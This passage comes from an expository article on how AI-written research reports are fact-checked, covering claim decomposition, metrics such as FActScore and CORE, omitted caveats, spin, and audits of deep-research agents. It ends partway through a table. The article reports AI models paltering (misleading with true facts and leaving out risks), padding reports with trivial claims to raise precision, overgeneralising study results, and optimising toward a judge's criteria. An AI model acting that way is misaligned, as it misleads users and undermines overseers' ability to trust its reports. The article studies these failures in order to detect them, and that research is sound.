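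Matching evidence to each claim may matter more than the size of the claims. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), giving each piece of a claim its own matching evidence raised F1 by about 6 points on one dataset. When every piece came with the same evidence for the whole claim, the gain disappeared, and on another dataset F1 fell by nearly 7 points. This fits ElementCheck's results, where a new search for the unclear parts of a sentence helped far more than retrieving more results for the whole sentence.

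ElementCheck also shows that a good verifier may need little splitting. On 2,468 sentences that both programs judged, it did about as well as VeriScore, which splits everything, at telling supported sentences from the rest (73.8% against VeriScore's 74.4%). It did better than VeriScore when the task also included distinguishing contradicted sentences from those without enough evidence (57.1% against 51.8%). However, its method of choosing which sentences to examine closely added little. With GPT-4o-mini giving the verdicts, it scored 66.1%, while simpler rules, including choosing at random, scored 65.1% to 65.7%.

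Splitting is therefore most likely to improve verdicts when a passage is long, the verifier is weak and each claim gets its own search. When the passage is a short sentence, the verifier is strong and every claim is checked against the same evidence, the errors introduced by splitting can easily cancel the gain. Even then, an overseer can still see from the separate claims which detail to correct.

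### Padding a report with easy claims

Precision treats all claims alike, so a writer can raise it by adding statements that nobody would dispute. In the original Elmford report, four of the five claims are supported. If the agent added that the footbridge exists, is a structure, can be walked on, has a length and is in Elmford, precision would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, but the traffic figure would still be wrong. F1@K doesn't prevent this, because the new claims also count towards $K$.

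Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained a small Mistral model to write biographies full of either trivial or repeated facts. They scored the biographies with FActScore, with and without their filter, Core.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

They also falsified about half of the supported facts in some ordinary biographies and then mixed in padding. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but never with Core.

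Core works between the splitter and the verifier. It starts from a short list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous". A model estimates the probability $p_i$ that claim $i$ is true given such statements, and the claim gets the weight

$$w_i = -\log p_i.$$

Using natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% certain in advance has a weight of about 0.01, while one with a 5% chance of being true has a weight of 3.0. Core then chooses the set of claims with the largest total weight, provided that no claim in the set implies another. "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11" implies "Michael Collins was a pilot", so Core can keep only one, and the first has more weight. Core also drops claims that follow from the list of obvious statements. Precision is the share of the remaining claims that have support.

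The weights also discourage a writer from asserting every possibility. If a text says a coin landed both heads and tails, a splitter may produce one claim for each, and one of them will be right. Core keeps the combined statement, which is false, so the text scores 0% instead of 50%.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Core won't stop every form of manipulation and depends on the models that judge probability and implication. Because Core measures whether a claim is surprising rather than useful, an agent could still pad the Elmford report with specific, distinct and true facts like the bridge's opening year, the architect's birthplace and the colour of the original paint.

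### What conformal filtering guarantees

Conformal filtering deletes doubtful claims until the rest meet a reliability target, instead of scoring the text as it stands. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tests a version that scores each claim by how closely it resembles documents relevant to the question. The program finds a cut-off score using answers whose claims have already been checked, then deletes every claim below that score from new answers. With a target of 95%, a new answer is guaranteed at least a 95% chance of containing no unsupported claim after filtering, provided that the earlier verdicts are correct and the new questions are exchangeable with the earlier ones, which roughly means that they come from the same mix. On three sets of general-knowledge questions, 96% to 97% of the filtered answers had no unsupported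 claims, compared with 56% to 76% before filtering, although a model supplied the verdicts. However, the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims. Between about half and nine-tenths of the answers ended up empty, and an empty answer counts as a success because it contains no errors. The guarantee describes the average over many answers, so it can't certify a single report, and a cut-off calibrated on trivia questions provides no guarantee for a report on a different subject, such as a footbridge.

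## Missing caveats and true facts that mislead

Even if every claim in a report has support, the report can still lead its reader to a bad decision. Suppose a woman asks an agent whether Neravil, an invented drug, would help her mother, who is 84, has kidney disease and has had a stroke. The agent returns this report:

> A 2024 trial compared Neravil with a placebo in 12,000 people who had had a stroke. After a year, second strokes were 30% less common among those taking Neravil. Serious side effects were equally common in both groups. Neravil is therefore a sensible choice for your mother.

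The first three sentences match the published trial, so a verifier would pass every claim in them. But the trial excluded people over 75 and people with kidney disease, so the mother could not have taken part. The investigators also stopped it after one year instead of the planned four because the benefit looked large. Trials stopped early for this reason tend to exaggerate the benefit, since chance may have inflated the early results, and they leave less time for side effects to appear.

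### Where the failures enter

| Failure | Example | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| The report lacks a caveat | The agent doesn't mention the age limit | Writing the report |
| The answer key lacks it too | The key asks about benefits and side effects, but not about who took part | Writing the key |
| A claim loses its qualifier | "Among people under 75, Neravil reduced strokes" becomes "Neravil reduced strokes" | Splitting |
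| True claims mislead together | The benefit comes from a trial of a high dose and the safety record from a trial of a low one | Writing the report, and then checking each claim alone |
| The conclusion doesn't follow | "Neravil is therefore a sensible choice for your mother" | Reasoning from the facts |

Checking the claims in a report can't reveal a missing caveat. An answer key may not reveal it either, because an assessor who wrote the key from a trial's abstract may not know, for example, that the trial had an age limit.

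When a splitter drops a qualifier, the reader of the report still sees it, but nobody checks it. If the agent had written "under 85" by mistake, the verifier would receive only the claim that Neravil reduced strokes, and would pass it. Some splitters discard whole caveats. The prompt Magomere and colleagues used excludes statements that information is lacking, pure conclusions, and unattributed speculation. Under those rules, both "the trial tells us nothing about people over 75" and the recommendation to the daughter would probably never reach the verifier.

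*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the problem as a gap between what statements mean and what readers infer from them. A claim can follow logically from its premises and still mislead, because readers conclude more than the premises support. The survey found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It adds that even a method that preserved truth might not preserve what the claim implied.

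In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead. In their example, an AI assistant says that an investment fund has historically "demonstrated strong returns" and leaves out the high risks. They found that training models on human approval made paltering more frequent and more harmful. An agent that has learned to please its readers may therefore leave out the caveats that would disappoint them.

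### Why votes undervalue caveats

Under the pyramid method, a caveat that only one careful writer noticed gets the lowest weight. The average pyramid that Passonneau and colleagues built for DUC 2005 shows how little such a caveat counts. It had two units of weight 7, three of weight 6, five of weight 5 and seven of weight 4. Together these make up the 17 units they allowed for a human summary, so the best possible total was

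$$2 \times 7 + 3 \times 6 + 5 \times 5 + 7 \times 4 = 85.$$

Leaving out a fact that all seven writers included lowers the score by 7/85 of the maximum, or 8.2%, while leaving out a caveat that only one included lowers it by 1/85, or 1.2%, even if the reader's decision depends on that caveat. If the allowance were 32 units, the average when every appearance of a unit counts, the maximum would be 125 and the reductions would be 5.6% and 0.8%.

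A summary can also get full marks while omitting every caveat that fewer than four writers mentioned. Adding such a caveat can even lower the original pyramid score, which compares a summary with the best one of the same size. A summary with the ten heaviest units scores 57/57. Adding a caveat of weight 1 raises its total to 58, but the best eleven units are worth 61, so its score drops to 58/61, or 0.95.

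Part of the problem is that the people who write the summaries may have a different reader in mind. Seven doctors summarising the Neravil trial for their colleagues might all leave out that it excluded people with kidney disease, but they would probably mention it if they were writing for the daughter. It would therefore help to tell the summary writers who the reader is.

Weighting the facts would not entirely solve the problem, because the score adds them up as if each fact's value were independent of the others. Suppose the benefit has a weight of 7 and the age limit a weight of 1. A report that states only the benefit scores 7, and one that states both scores 8. For the daughter, the first report may be worse than no report, since it could persuade her to give her mother a drug that nobody has tested on people her mother's age. No positive weight for the benefit can account for this,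 because the benefit's value to her depends on whether the report also states the age limit.

Another option is to grade omissions by the harm they could do. *Demo* (2025) describes a group of cooperating models that lists what an answer leaves out and rates the harm of each omission on a five-step scale from "none" to "high". Another model then reviews the explanations and ratings and requests corrections. With such ratings, leaving out the age limit could count for more than leaving out the size of the trial, but someone would still have to test whether the models' ratings match doctors' ratings.

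### Summaries that claim more than their sources

Agents build reports by summarising sources, and summaries often omit qualifiers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: a result about particular participants becomes a statement about a whole category of people, the past tense becomes the present, or a finding becomes a recommendation.

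Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion by these criteria. The table shows how many of the models' summaries had one under each set of instructions.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

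Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse and, across all the tests, nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is, and the odds were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. The researchers also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

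These figures count changes in wording, some of them minor. One summary counted as broader because it said that coffee "does not" significantly increase a type of irregular heartbeat, where the abstract said "did not". The researchers did not judge whether the broader conclusions were warranted, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, so models can evidently do this task without much broadening.

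Other examples from Peters and Chin-Yee are more serious. One trial found that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test whether a verifier would object, but a lenient one could easily accept the summary, since the trial did find that the drug worked. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that training models to treat scientific sources as reliable, which is meant to reduce misinformation, may make them more likely to accept such unqualified generalisations.

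Sometimes the qualifier is in a part of the source that the agent didn't read. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The study covered one model and a few journals from a single publisher. If this holds more widely, an agent that can't get past a paywall may report an abstract faithfully and still overstate the paper's findings, and a verifier that reads only the same abstract won't catch the overstatement.

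The abstract itself may exaggerate. Medical researchers use "spin" for writing that makes a treatment look better than the results do, for instance by emphasizing a minor success after the main test has failed. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models 30 cancer-trial abstracts that presented a treatment as effective although it had not significantly improved any main outcome. They also gave the models versions from which researchers in an earlier study had removed the spin. Experts in that earlier study rated the treatments 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 when they read the spun version, and the difference was larger for every model.

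The models could often recognise spin when asked directly. They averaged 67% accuracy on a test where guessing would get 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Yet even the models that did well on this test rated the treatments much more favourably after reading the spun abstracts, and spin also carried over into the plain-language summaries they wrote. So an overseer can't assume that a model able to find an exaggeration will correct for it unprompted.

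Spin is common enough to matter. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* reports that a model flagged 44.6% of 663 psychiatric abstracts as possibly or probably containing spin. On a test set, the same model had caught every abstract with spin and wrongly flagged 9% of those without it. If those rates held for the 663 abstracts, about 39% of them would actually contain spin.

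### True facts that are false together

Claims can also pass individually because different evidence supports each one. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, gave language models passages about those people, and asked for a biography. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the birth year of a swimmer with the death year of an American football figure of the same name. FActScore gave this account a score of 100% because it checks each fact against the whole of Wikipedia.

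Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that fits the group best and checks every fact in the group against that page alone. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
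| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama copied more faithfully from the passages than Tulu (the first score) but was worse at telling people apart (the second). The test used old models and names chosen to cause confusion, so we can't infer much about a modern agent from the size of the gap. Still, an agent could similarly mix up two drug doses, two editions of a survey or two companies with similar names.

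Chiang and Lee also mention that their method does not cover false connections between true facts. For example, Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain and Tokyo has about 14 million people, but a sentence that joins these facts with "because" is nonsense. A splitter that returns only the two facts drops the false causal claim, so checking them would not reveal the error.

The order of events in a story can suggest a false cause even without the word "because". Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* with the MontageLie benchmark. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had GPT-4o-mini break each into a list of events, shuffled the events, and had the model write a smooth story with the events in the new order. In one example, the true story is that Mike's violence led Amy to leave him, and she then went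 out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

The researchers then measured how often each method gave the correct summary a higher score than the shuffled one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. All the methods in the table used GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Heavily shuffled | Slightly shuffled | Average over four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
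| FActScore | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| Reading the whole summary | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than chance, as one would expect of a method that ignores order. DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues designed for the task, separates events from descriptions that hold regardless of order, such as "octopuses have three hearts". It checks both kinds of claim and then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source. Let $S_E$ and $S_D$ be the shares of events and descriptions that pass, $\alpha$ the share of all claims that are events, and $n$ the number of correct events. Then

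$$S_O = 1 - \frac{\text{pairs of events in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2},$$

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_O + (1-\alpha)\, S_D.$$

Suppose a barge hit the Elmford footbridge, cracks appeared in the pier, a contractor began drilling and the council closed the bridge. A report that puts the drilling before the cracks makes the contractor look responsible for them. The four events form six pairs, and one pair is in the wrong order, so the score falls from 1 to 0.83. In a report with 20 events there are 190 pairs, and the same reversal would lower the score by only about half a percentage point. An overseer would do better to ask for a list of the reversed pairs than to rely on the score.

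MontageLie may exaggerate the danger for research reports, which often date their events. If the report dated the start of drilling to January and the source dated it to March, an ordinary claim check would catch the error. The benchmark also consists entirely of model-written stories. The largest open model tested had 70 billion parameters, so stronger current models may well do better.

### Half-truths

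Political fact-checkers have long dealt with true statements that leave something out. The website PolitiFact rates a claim as "true" only if it is accurate and complete. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, used its ratings to build a collection of about 15,000 claims. In their opening example, a politician boasts that unemployment is at a 50-year low and says this shows the government's policies are working. The figure is right, but most of the new jobs are part-time or gig work, and many people have stopped looking for a job and so no longer count as unemployed.

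Their program, TRACER, reviews the verdict of an ordinary fact-checking program in three steps. First, it sorts the evidence into what the claim mentions and what it leaves out. Then a model states the conclusion that readers are likely to draw from the claim, such as that the economy is healthy. Finally, the program lists assumptions behind this conclusion, checks whether the conclusion would still hold if each were false, and looks for omitted evidence about any whose falsity would undermine it. For the Neravil report, one such assumption would be that the people in the trial resembled the mother.

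Adding TRACER to a fact-checking program called HiSS raised the share of half-truths it found from 37.9% to 66.8%, in a test on 2,000 claims of which 406 were half-true. The combined program found about 117 more half-truths than HiSS alone, but it also wrongly labelled almost 90 more claims as half-true. Only 55.3% of the claims it labelled half-true were correctly labelled.

The test also made the search easier than it would be in practice, because the evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles. Journalists had already found the missing facts, and the program only had to recognise their importance. Someone checking an AI report has to find them first. *The Warrant Gap* has a separate label, "undercutter", for evidence that supports a claim until one considers the missing conditions, but acknowledges that its method does not solve this problem.

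*RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, found a similar pattern. Given a claim and its context, models could often work out how readers would interpret a message and what its author wanted. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when it did so by leaving something out.

An omission can be much easier to fix than to find. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examined news previews that mislead by omission and found that missing background was the main cause. Adding that background or a condition was often enough to prevent the wrong inference. The Neravil report would need one more sentence, about the age limit and kidney disease, and a different conclusion.

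### Writing caveats into the key

The most direct remedy is to put caveats in the answer key and grade them as vital. If the key has four vital nuggets and one is the trial's age limit, a report that omits it loses 25 percentage points of recall, compared with about 1% of the maximum under the pyramid weights. An overseer could go further and fail any report that omits one of the most important caveats, however many other facts it contains. The overseer could also add an "avoid" nugget to catch the statement that Neravil suits people over 75.

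This works only for caveats that the assessor knows about, and learning about them means reading more than abstracts. It would take less work to write standard questions for each type of source, which can be done without knowing the answers. For a trial, the assessor could ask whom it excluded, whether it ran to its planned end and whether its main outcome improved. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) grouped the omissions that its program found in news articles into eight types, including missing comparisons, played-down risks and neglected points of view, and a similar list could suggest questions for other sources.

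Asking three questions about each of ten important studies would take an hour and a half, at three minutes per question, if the papers contain the answers. Some do not. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) cites a finding that 27% of biomedical papers do not discuss limitations at all. A specialist may notice what such a paper leaves out, but comparing the report with its sources will not reveal it.

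It also makes sense to count a caveat as matched only if it appears near the finding it limits. A report could recommend Neravil on its first page and mention the age limit only in an appendix, and an assessor who checks only whether the caveat appears somewhere would give full credit.

### Keeping qualifiers and connections

Keeping qualifiers attached to their claims prevents them from being lost in splitting. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a splitting prompt that makes implicit relations of time, cause and comparison explicit, and adds presuppositions. A verifier is less likely to pass "Among people under 75, Neravil reduced second strokes by 30% compared with a placebo over one year" by mistake than "Neravil reduced strokes". But the extra details cause more false alarms, and the verifier has to report which detail failed.

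A second check can show whether the splitter has lost anything. Huang measures completeness by joining the claims back together and estimating the probability that they support the original sentence. "Neravil reduced strokes" does not imply that it reduced them among people under 75, so losing that qualifier should lower the probability. In principle, the same test would catch the lost "because" in the sentence about Mount Fuji. The check takes one more model call per sentence, or about 250 for a 5,000-word report, and it can't restore a caveat that the agent never wrote.

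To catch true claims that mislead together, a checker has to look at more than one at a time. Comparing every claim with every other quickly becomes impractical. A report with 580 claims, a plausible number for 5,000 words, has

$$\frac{580 \times 579}{2} = 167{,}910$$

pairs. Grouping the claims by subject, as Chiang and Lee do, makes this manageable. With 58 groups of ten, there are 2,610 pairs within groups, which a model could check in the time a person would need for a few dozen. The saving depends on the grouping. If the benefit of the high dose and the safety of the low dose end up in different groups, nobody will compare them.

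Chiang and Lee's automatic version, which uses models, counted the separate biographies in a text almost as well as people did. But it gave Llama's biographies a D-FActScore of 86.4%, whereas people gave them 78.4%, so it overlooked many facts that belonged to someone else.

### Reading the whole argument

None of these checks tests whether the recommendation to the daughter follows from the evidence. To test that, someone has to read the report as an argument and work out what each conclusion depends on. Neravil is a sensible choice only if the trial found a real benefit, the benefit applies to people like the mother, and the risks to her are acceptable. If any of these conditions fails, the recommendation is wrong, even if the report's claims score highly on average.

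*TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a fact-checking program that combines its verdicts in this way, following the logical structure of the original statement. People can more easily see why a statement failed, but the program is slower and more complicated. Someone also has to list the right premises. A program that left out the second condition for Neravil would approve the recommendation even if its logic were valid.

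Conclusions are easier to check when they are calculations. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a program that compares financial claims with companies' filed data and uses a logic solver to check the arithmetic. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92. But no solver could determine whether the results of a trial of younger patients are useful for an 84-year-old.

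For a person, reading the argument is the fastest check. At 250 words a minute, 5,000 words take 20 minutes, compared with twelve and a half hours to check every sentence. But the reader needs to know the subject, or at least the usual weaknesses of the evidence, and readers agree less on the verdicts. When Liang and colleagues asked people to identify paltering, empty rhetoric and similar faults, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.03 to 0.18, compared with 0.49 to 0.68 for people matching summaries to pyramids at DUC 2005. A model's judgements matched the human majority 70% to 90% of the time, and always when at least 80% of the people agreed, so blatant cases may be easy to recognise even though the boundary is vague.

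Asking for the missing fact instead of a general verdict makes such a reading easier to check. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) does this for news by writing out what is missing, while most earlier programs only label an omission. An overseer can check the statement "The report omits that the trial excluded people over 75" by answering two yes-or-no questions: does the trial paper give that age limit, and does the report leave it out? "This report may mislead" doesn't tell the overseer what to check. A model or a specialist may need broad knowledge to suspect the omission, but the daughter could confirm it herself in a few minutes if she has the paper.

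## What audits of AI research reports have found

Researchers first tried these methods on biographies, news summaries and answers of a few hundred words. Since 2025 they have also checked the long reports written by research agents, which companies often sell as "deep research". Many of these audits grade each report with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that may cover reasoning and style as well as facts.

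### Facts lost in the writing

*Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) introduced CLAIMPROBE, an audit that splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. It measures hallucination (claims that the evidence doesn't support), misattribution (claims credited to the wrong source), citation hygiene (whether the citations are in good order) and recall of the facts that the report needs. Because the audit compares the report with retrieved evidence, an omission is a fact that the agent had but left out. If the Elmford agent had opened the inspection file and ignored the passage about the pier, the audit could catch that, but probably not if the agent had never found the file.

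Wu found that strong systems can omit key evidence and misattribute claims while their rubric scores stay stable. For example, a rubric might require the Elmford report to explain the bridge's structural problems. A good account of the corrosion could satisfy that criterion even if the report omitted the pier. The score would also be the same if the report credited a builder's quote to the inspector.

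Wu then replaced only the report writer in three existing research systems. The new writer, CLAIMWRITER, extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline based on the request, and drafts each section from claims that stay linked to those sources. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5 without any better searching, and recall of necessary facts rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7.

Overall report quality stayed about the same. This is encouraging for CLAIMWRITER, since a report assembled from separate facts could easily read badly. But it also means that the quality scores were barely sensitive to the removal of most of the hallucinations. The results call for caution, partly because Wu designed both the audit and the writer, and both treat a report as a set of claims linked to sources. CRUCIBLE's results with Auto-ARGUE showed how much a system can gain by working to its judge's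 criteria.

The links also help when a source changes. If the builder raised the quote for the Elmford repairs, CLAIMWRITER could revise only the passages that depend on it. In Wu's tests, it carried changed facts into revised reports more often and more cost-effectively than other updating methods did.

Some research systems divide the work among several agents, so errors can arise in more places. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces each citation error to the agent that introduced it. In two systems with stronger models, the coordinating agent mostly made citation errors, while hallucination was more common elsewhere. A system with a smaller model hallucinated at every stage. Changes aimed at these faults added about 5 percentage points to the share of claims that their cited sources support, without lowering the quality of the reports.

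### Claims without a citation

A report can look much better supported if the checker ignores text without citations. *Wyvern* (2026) describes a system that writes illustrated reports and revises its claims before finishing. Sources supported 94.6% of the claims in its reports when the count excluded paragraphs without citations, but only 73.8% when it included them. *ResearcherBench* (2025) found a similar gap when older commercial agents answered questions about AI research. OpenAI's agent scored 0.84 for faithfulness to its sources but 0.34 for groundedness, which falls when content has no citation.

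In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to check uncited claims as well as cited ones. Their benchmark has 50 report requests in 13 fields. Experts adapted the requests from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and removed anything that gave away the answer.

A model splits each report into claims and sorts them into six types. Claims of the first type have their own citations. Claims of the next two types have none, but something elsewhere in the report supports them. For these, the model looks for earlier sentences that each claim depends on and collects their citations. The verifier then checks the claim against all of those sources and any cited in its own sentence.

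Suppose the Elmford report cites the inspection for the corrosion and later says, without a citation, that the corroded cables can't carry a crowd. The verifier would look for support in the inspection file. If the model picked the wrong earlier sentence, the verifier would look in the wrong file.

The verifier doesn't check the remaining three types, which include headings, opinions and claims with no identifiable support. The KPMG report's claim about the Emirates "chatbot" would probably fall into this group. DEER also measures how much of a report has evidence behind it, so a report with many unsupported claims could score lower, but the score wouldn't show whether any particular claim is true.

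Han and colleagues tested each step separately. GPT-5 mini found about 92% of the claims that people had listed. It was much worse at sorting them into types, with an F1 score of 69 out of 100, and a misclassified claim may never reach the verifier. Its verdicts had an F1 of 87 when it checked claims one at a time and 92 when it checked twenty together, at about a quarter of the cost. Small claims are useful, but a verifier doesn't have to judge each one separately. The verdicts may be less accurate on other material. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which even models trained to judge citations levelled off at an F1 of about 80.

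### Better reports with worse evidence

DEER's other scores come from a rubric of 101 items that is the same for every report. A model reads the report and scores it from 1 to 10 on each item, without opening the sources. The table shows average scores for some of the systems tested, all of which used 2025 models.

| System | Fulfils the request | Sound analysis | Format and style | Information integrity |
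|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no search | 5.57 | 6.18 | 8.06 | 2.11 |
| GPT-5 with search | 5.57 | 6.08 | 8.15 | 5.63 |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4.67 | 5.29 | 7.66 | 7.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 4.96 | 5.48 | 8.10 | 2.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 4.52 | 5.13 | 7.41 | 7.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 as a research agent | 4.53 | 5.22 | 7.22 | 6.04 |

The last column comes from the claim check, and the others come from the rubric. Every system did well on format and style but much worse on fulfilling the request. Many of the research agents' reports did not make clear what they covered, what they left out and what they assumed.

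Models that wrote from memory scored worst on evidence but at least as well on analysis as the same models with search. Han and colleagues suggest that material from many sources can make the argument less clear. Another possible explanation is that a judge who doesn't open the sources finds confident prose from memory easier to approve. Someone choosing a system by its rubric marks for analysis would have picked one whose claims were hardest to confirm. But the low integrity marks don't prove that those claims were false, because the check relies on the sources a report cites, and a model that can't search can cite few.

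### What a judge gains from an expert's list

Han and colleagues tested how closely models' ratings matched experts'. They collected two expert ratings for each of 45 reports. Five models then rated the reports, first without detailed criteria and then with one more aid added at each step.

| What the models had | Correlation with experts | Same preference between two reports | Krippendorff's alpha among the models |
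|---|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall rating | 0.64 | 66% | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions of quality | 0.67 | 80% | 0.32 |
| The 101 rubric items | 0.62 | 78% | 0.33 |
| Experts' notes on the question | 0.75 | 84% | 0.55 |
| *Two experts compared* | *0.81* | *79%* | |

Expanding the rubric from a few broad dimensions to 101 items didn't raise the correlation. It rose only when the models also had an expert's notes listing, as checkable statements, what an adequate report on that question should contain. These notes are close to an answer key. A model can tell whether a report discusses its limitations but may need an expert to identify which limitation matters. The models received the notes only along with the rubric, so the experiment can't show how well the notes would have worked without it.

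### Questions whose answers change

In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) tested 17 systems on 100 requests that need current information. They surveyed users about what they would ask a research agent and had experts write the requests. GPT-5 drafted a checklist for each request, and other experts corrected it. The work took more than 1,500 hours.

One request is for a report on the US market for enterprise AI services. Its nine checklist items include whether the report gives the market's size for 2024 and 2025 and whether it focuses on the United States. Unlike the nuggets of Mayfield and colleagues, these items have no accepted answers, because the right answer may change before someone runs the test. A report with the wrong market size would therefore pass, and only the separate citation check could expose the error.

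Wang and colleagues graded each quality differently. A model answers yes-or-no checklist questions for coverage, counts errors for logic and consistency, and compares two reports side by side for depth of analysis. In early trials, they asked models for a single rating, such as a score from 0 to 10, but the results agreed with people less than 60% of the time on every quality measured. The models tended to rate a report as good overall and then stop checking for errors. The methods they adopted agreed much better with people. They tested three models as judges but dropped Claude 4 Sonnet because it matched experts poorly, leaving Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

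This seems to conflict with DEER, where finer criteria didn't help. DEER used the same items for every question, and the judge scored each item on a ten-point scale. The LiveResearchBench checklists are specific to a request and need only a yes or no, so small questions may help mainly when they are about something definite.

Wang and colleagues found that most of the systems they tested were good at collecting information but struggled to produce insight from it. The systems were from 2025, so current agents may do better.

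### Judges that can search

A judge that reads only a report and its citations can't check whether a fact has changed. If the Elmford report accurately cites an outdated repair estimate, the judge has no basis for marking the estimate wrong.

In *DREAM*, Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a "Mirage of Synthesis", in which fluent writing and well-matched citations can conceal errors of fact and reasoning. They argue that a judge needs abilities comparable to those of the agent it judges. DREAM therefore combines fixed measures with measures devised for each request by an agent with search tools. That agent can look for newer information, check facts and write questions that test the report's reasoning. In controlled tests, DREAM was significantly more sensitive to factual errors and outdated information than existing benchmarks.

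Sensitivity is only half of what an overseer needs, since a judge that objected to everything would also catch every error. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) gives an idea of how many objections can be wrong, though it concerns short answers and not reports. An automatic verifier compared claims with a collection of guidelines and rejected 606 of them. An audit, in which a clinician confirmed the real errors, sorted the rejections:

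| What the audit found | Claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 |
| The claim agreed with the guidelines, and the verifier was wrong | 235 |
| The claim was correct according to an outside source | 50 |
| The claim followed a different version of the guidelines | 37 |

Fewer than half of the rejections were real errors. A judge with search might help with cases like those in the last row by finding out which version is current, but it might not help with the 235 claims that the verifier rejected even though they agreed with the guidelines it had.

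### Following a fact back to its page

A test is hard to repeat when its judges search the live web. *RAVine* (Xu, Long and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving agents a fixed collection of almost 11 million web pages. It uses 84 of the questions from the TREC 2024 RAG track.

Like AutoNuggetizer, RAVine has a model extract nuggets from relevant passages and grade them vital or okay. But it also records which pages each nugget came from, and it has no fixed limit on the length of the key for most questions. Full matches earn 1 point and partial matches 0.5, and okay nuggets have half the weight of vital ones. If $s^v$ and $s^o$ are the points for vital and okay nuggets, and $N_v$ and $N_o$ are the numbers of each in the key, the score for completeness is

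$$\frac{\sum s^v + 0.5 \sum s^o}{N_v + 0.5 N_o}.$$

If a report fully matches two of three vital nuggets, partly matches the third, and fully matches one of two okay nuggets, it scores (2.5 + 0.5)/(3 + 1), or 0.75.

The program splits the report at each citation and treats the text leading up to it as one block. The nuggets in a block determine which pages it should cite. If the facts in a block came from the inspection file and the builder's quote, but the block cites the inspection file and a local history, citation recall and precision are both 1/2.

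This avoids checking every citation separately, but it has two drawbacks. A citation to another page that supports the fact equally well counts as wrong if the model didn't extract the nugget from that page. And a block that matches no nugget has no list of correct pages to compare with its citations, so false claims in it can go undetected.

Xu and colleagues found that models often wrote from memory instead of from what their searches returned, and that good searching didn't necessarily lead to a good final answer. They tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, but Wu's experiment a year later also suggests that good searching isn't enough, since a different writer produced much better reports from the same searches.

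The table compares the five audits.

| Audit | Unit checked | Precision or recall | Human input | Agreement with people, or other test | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
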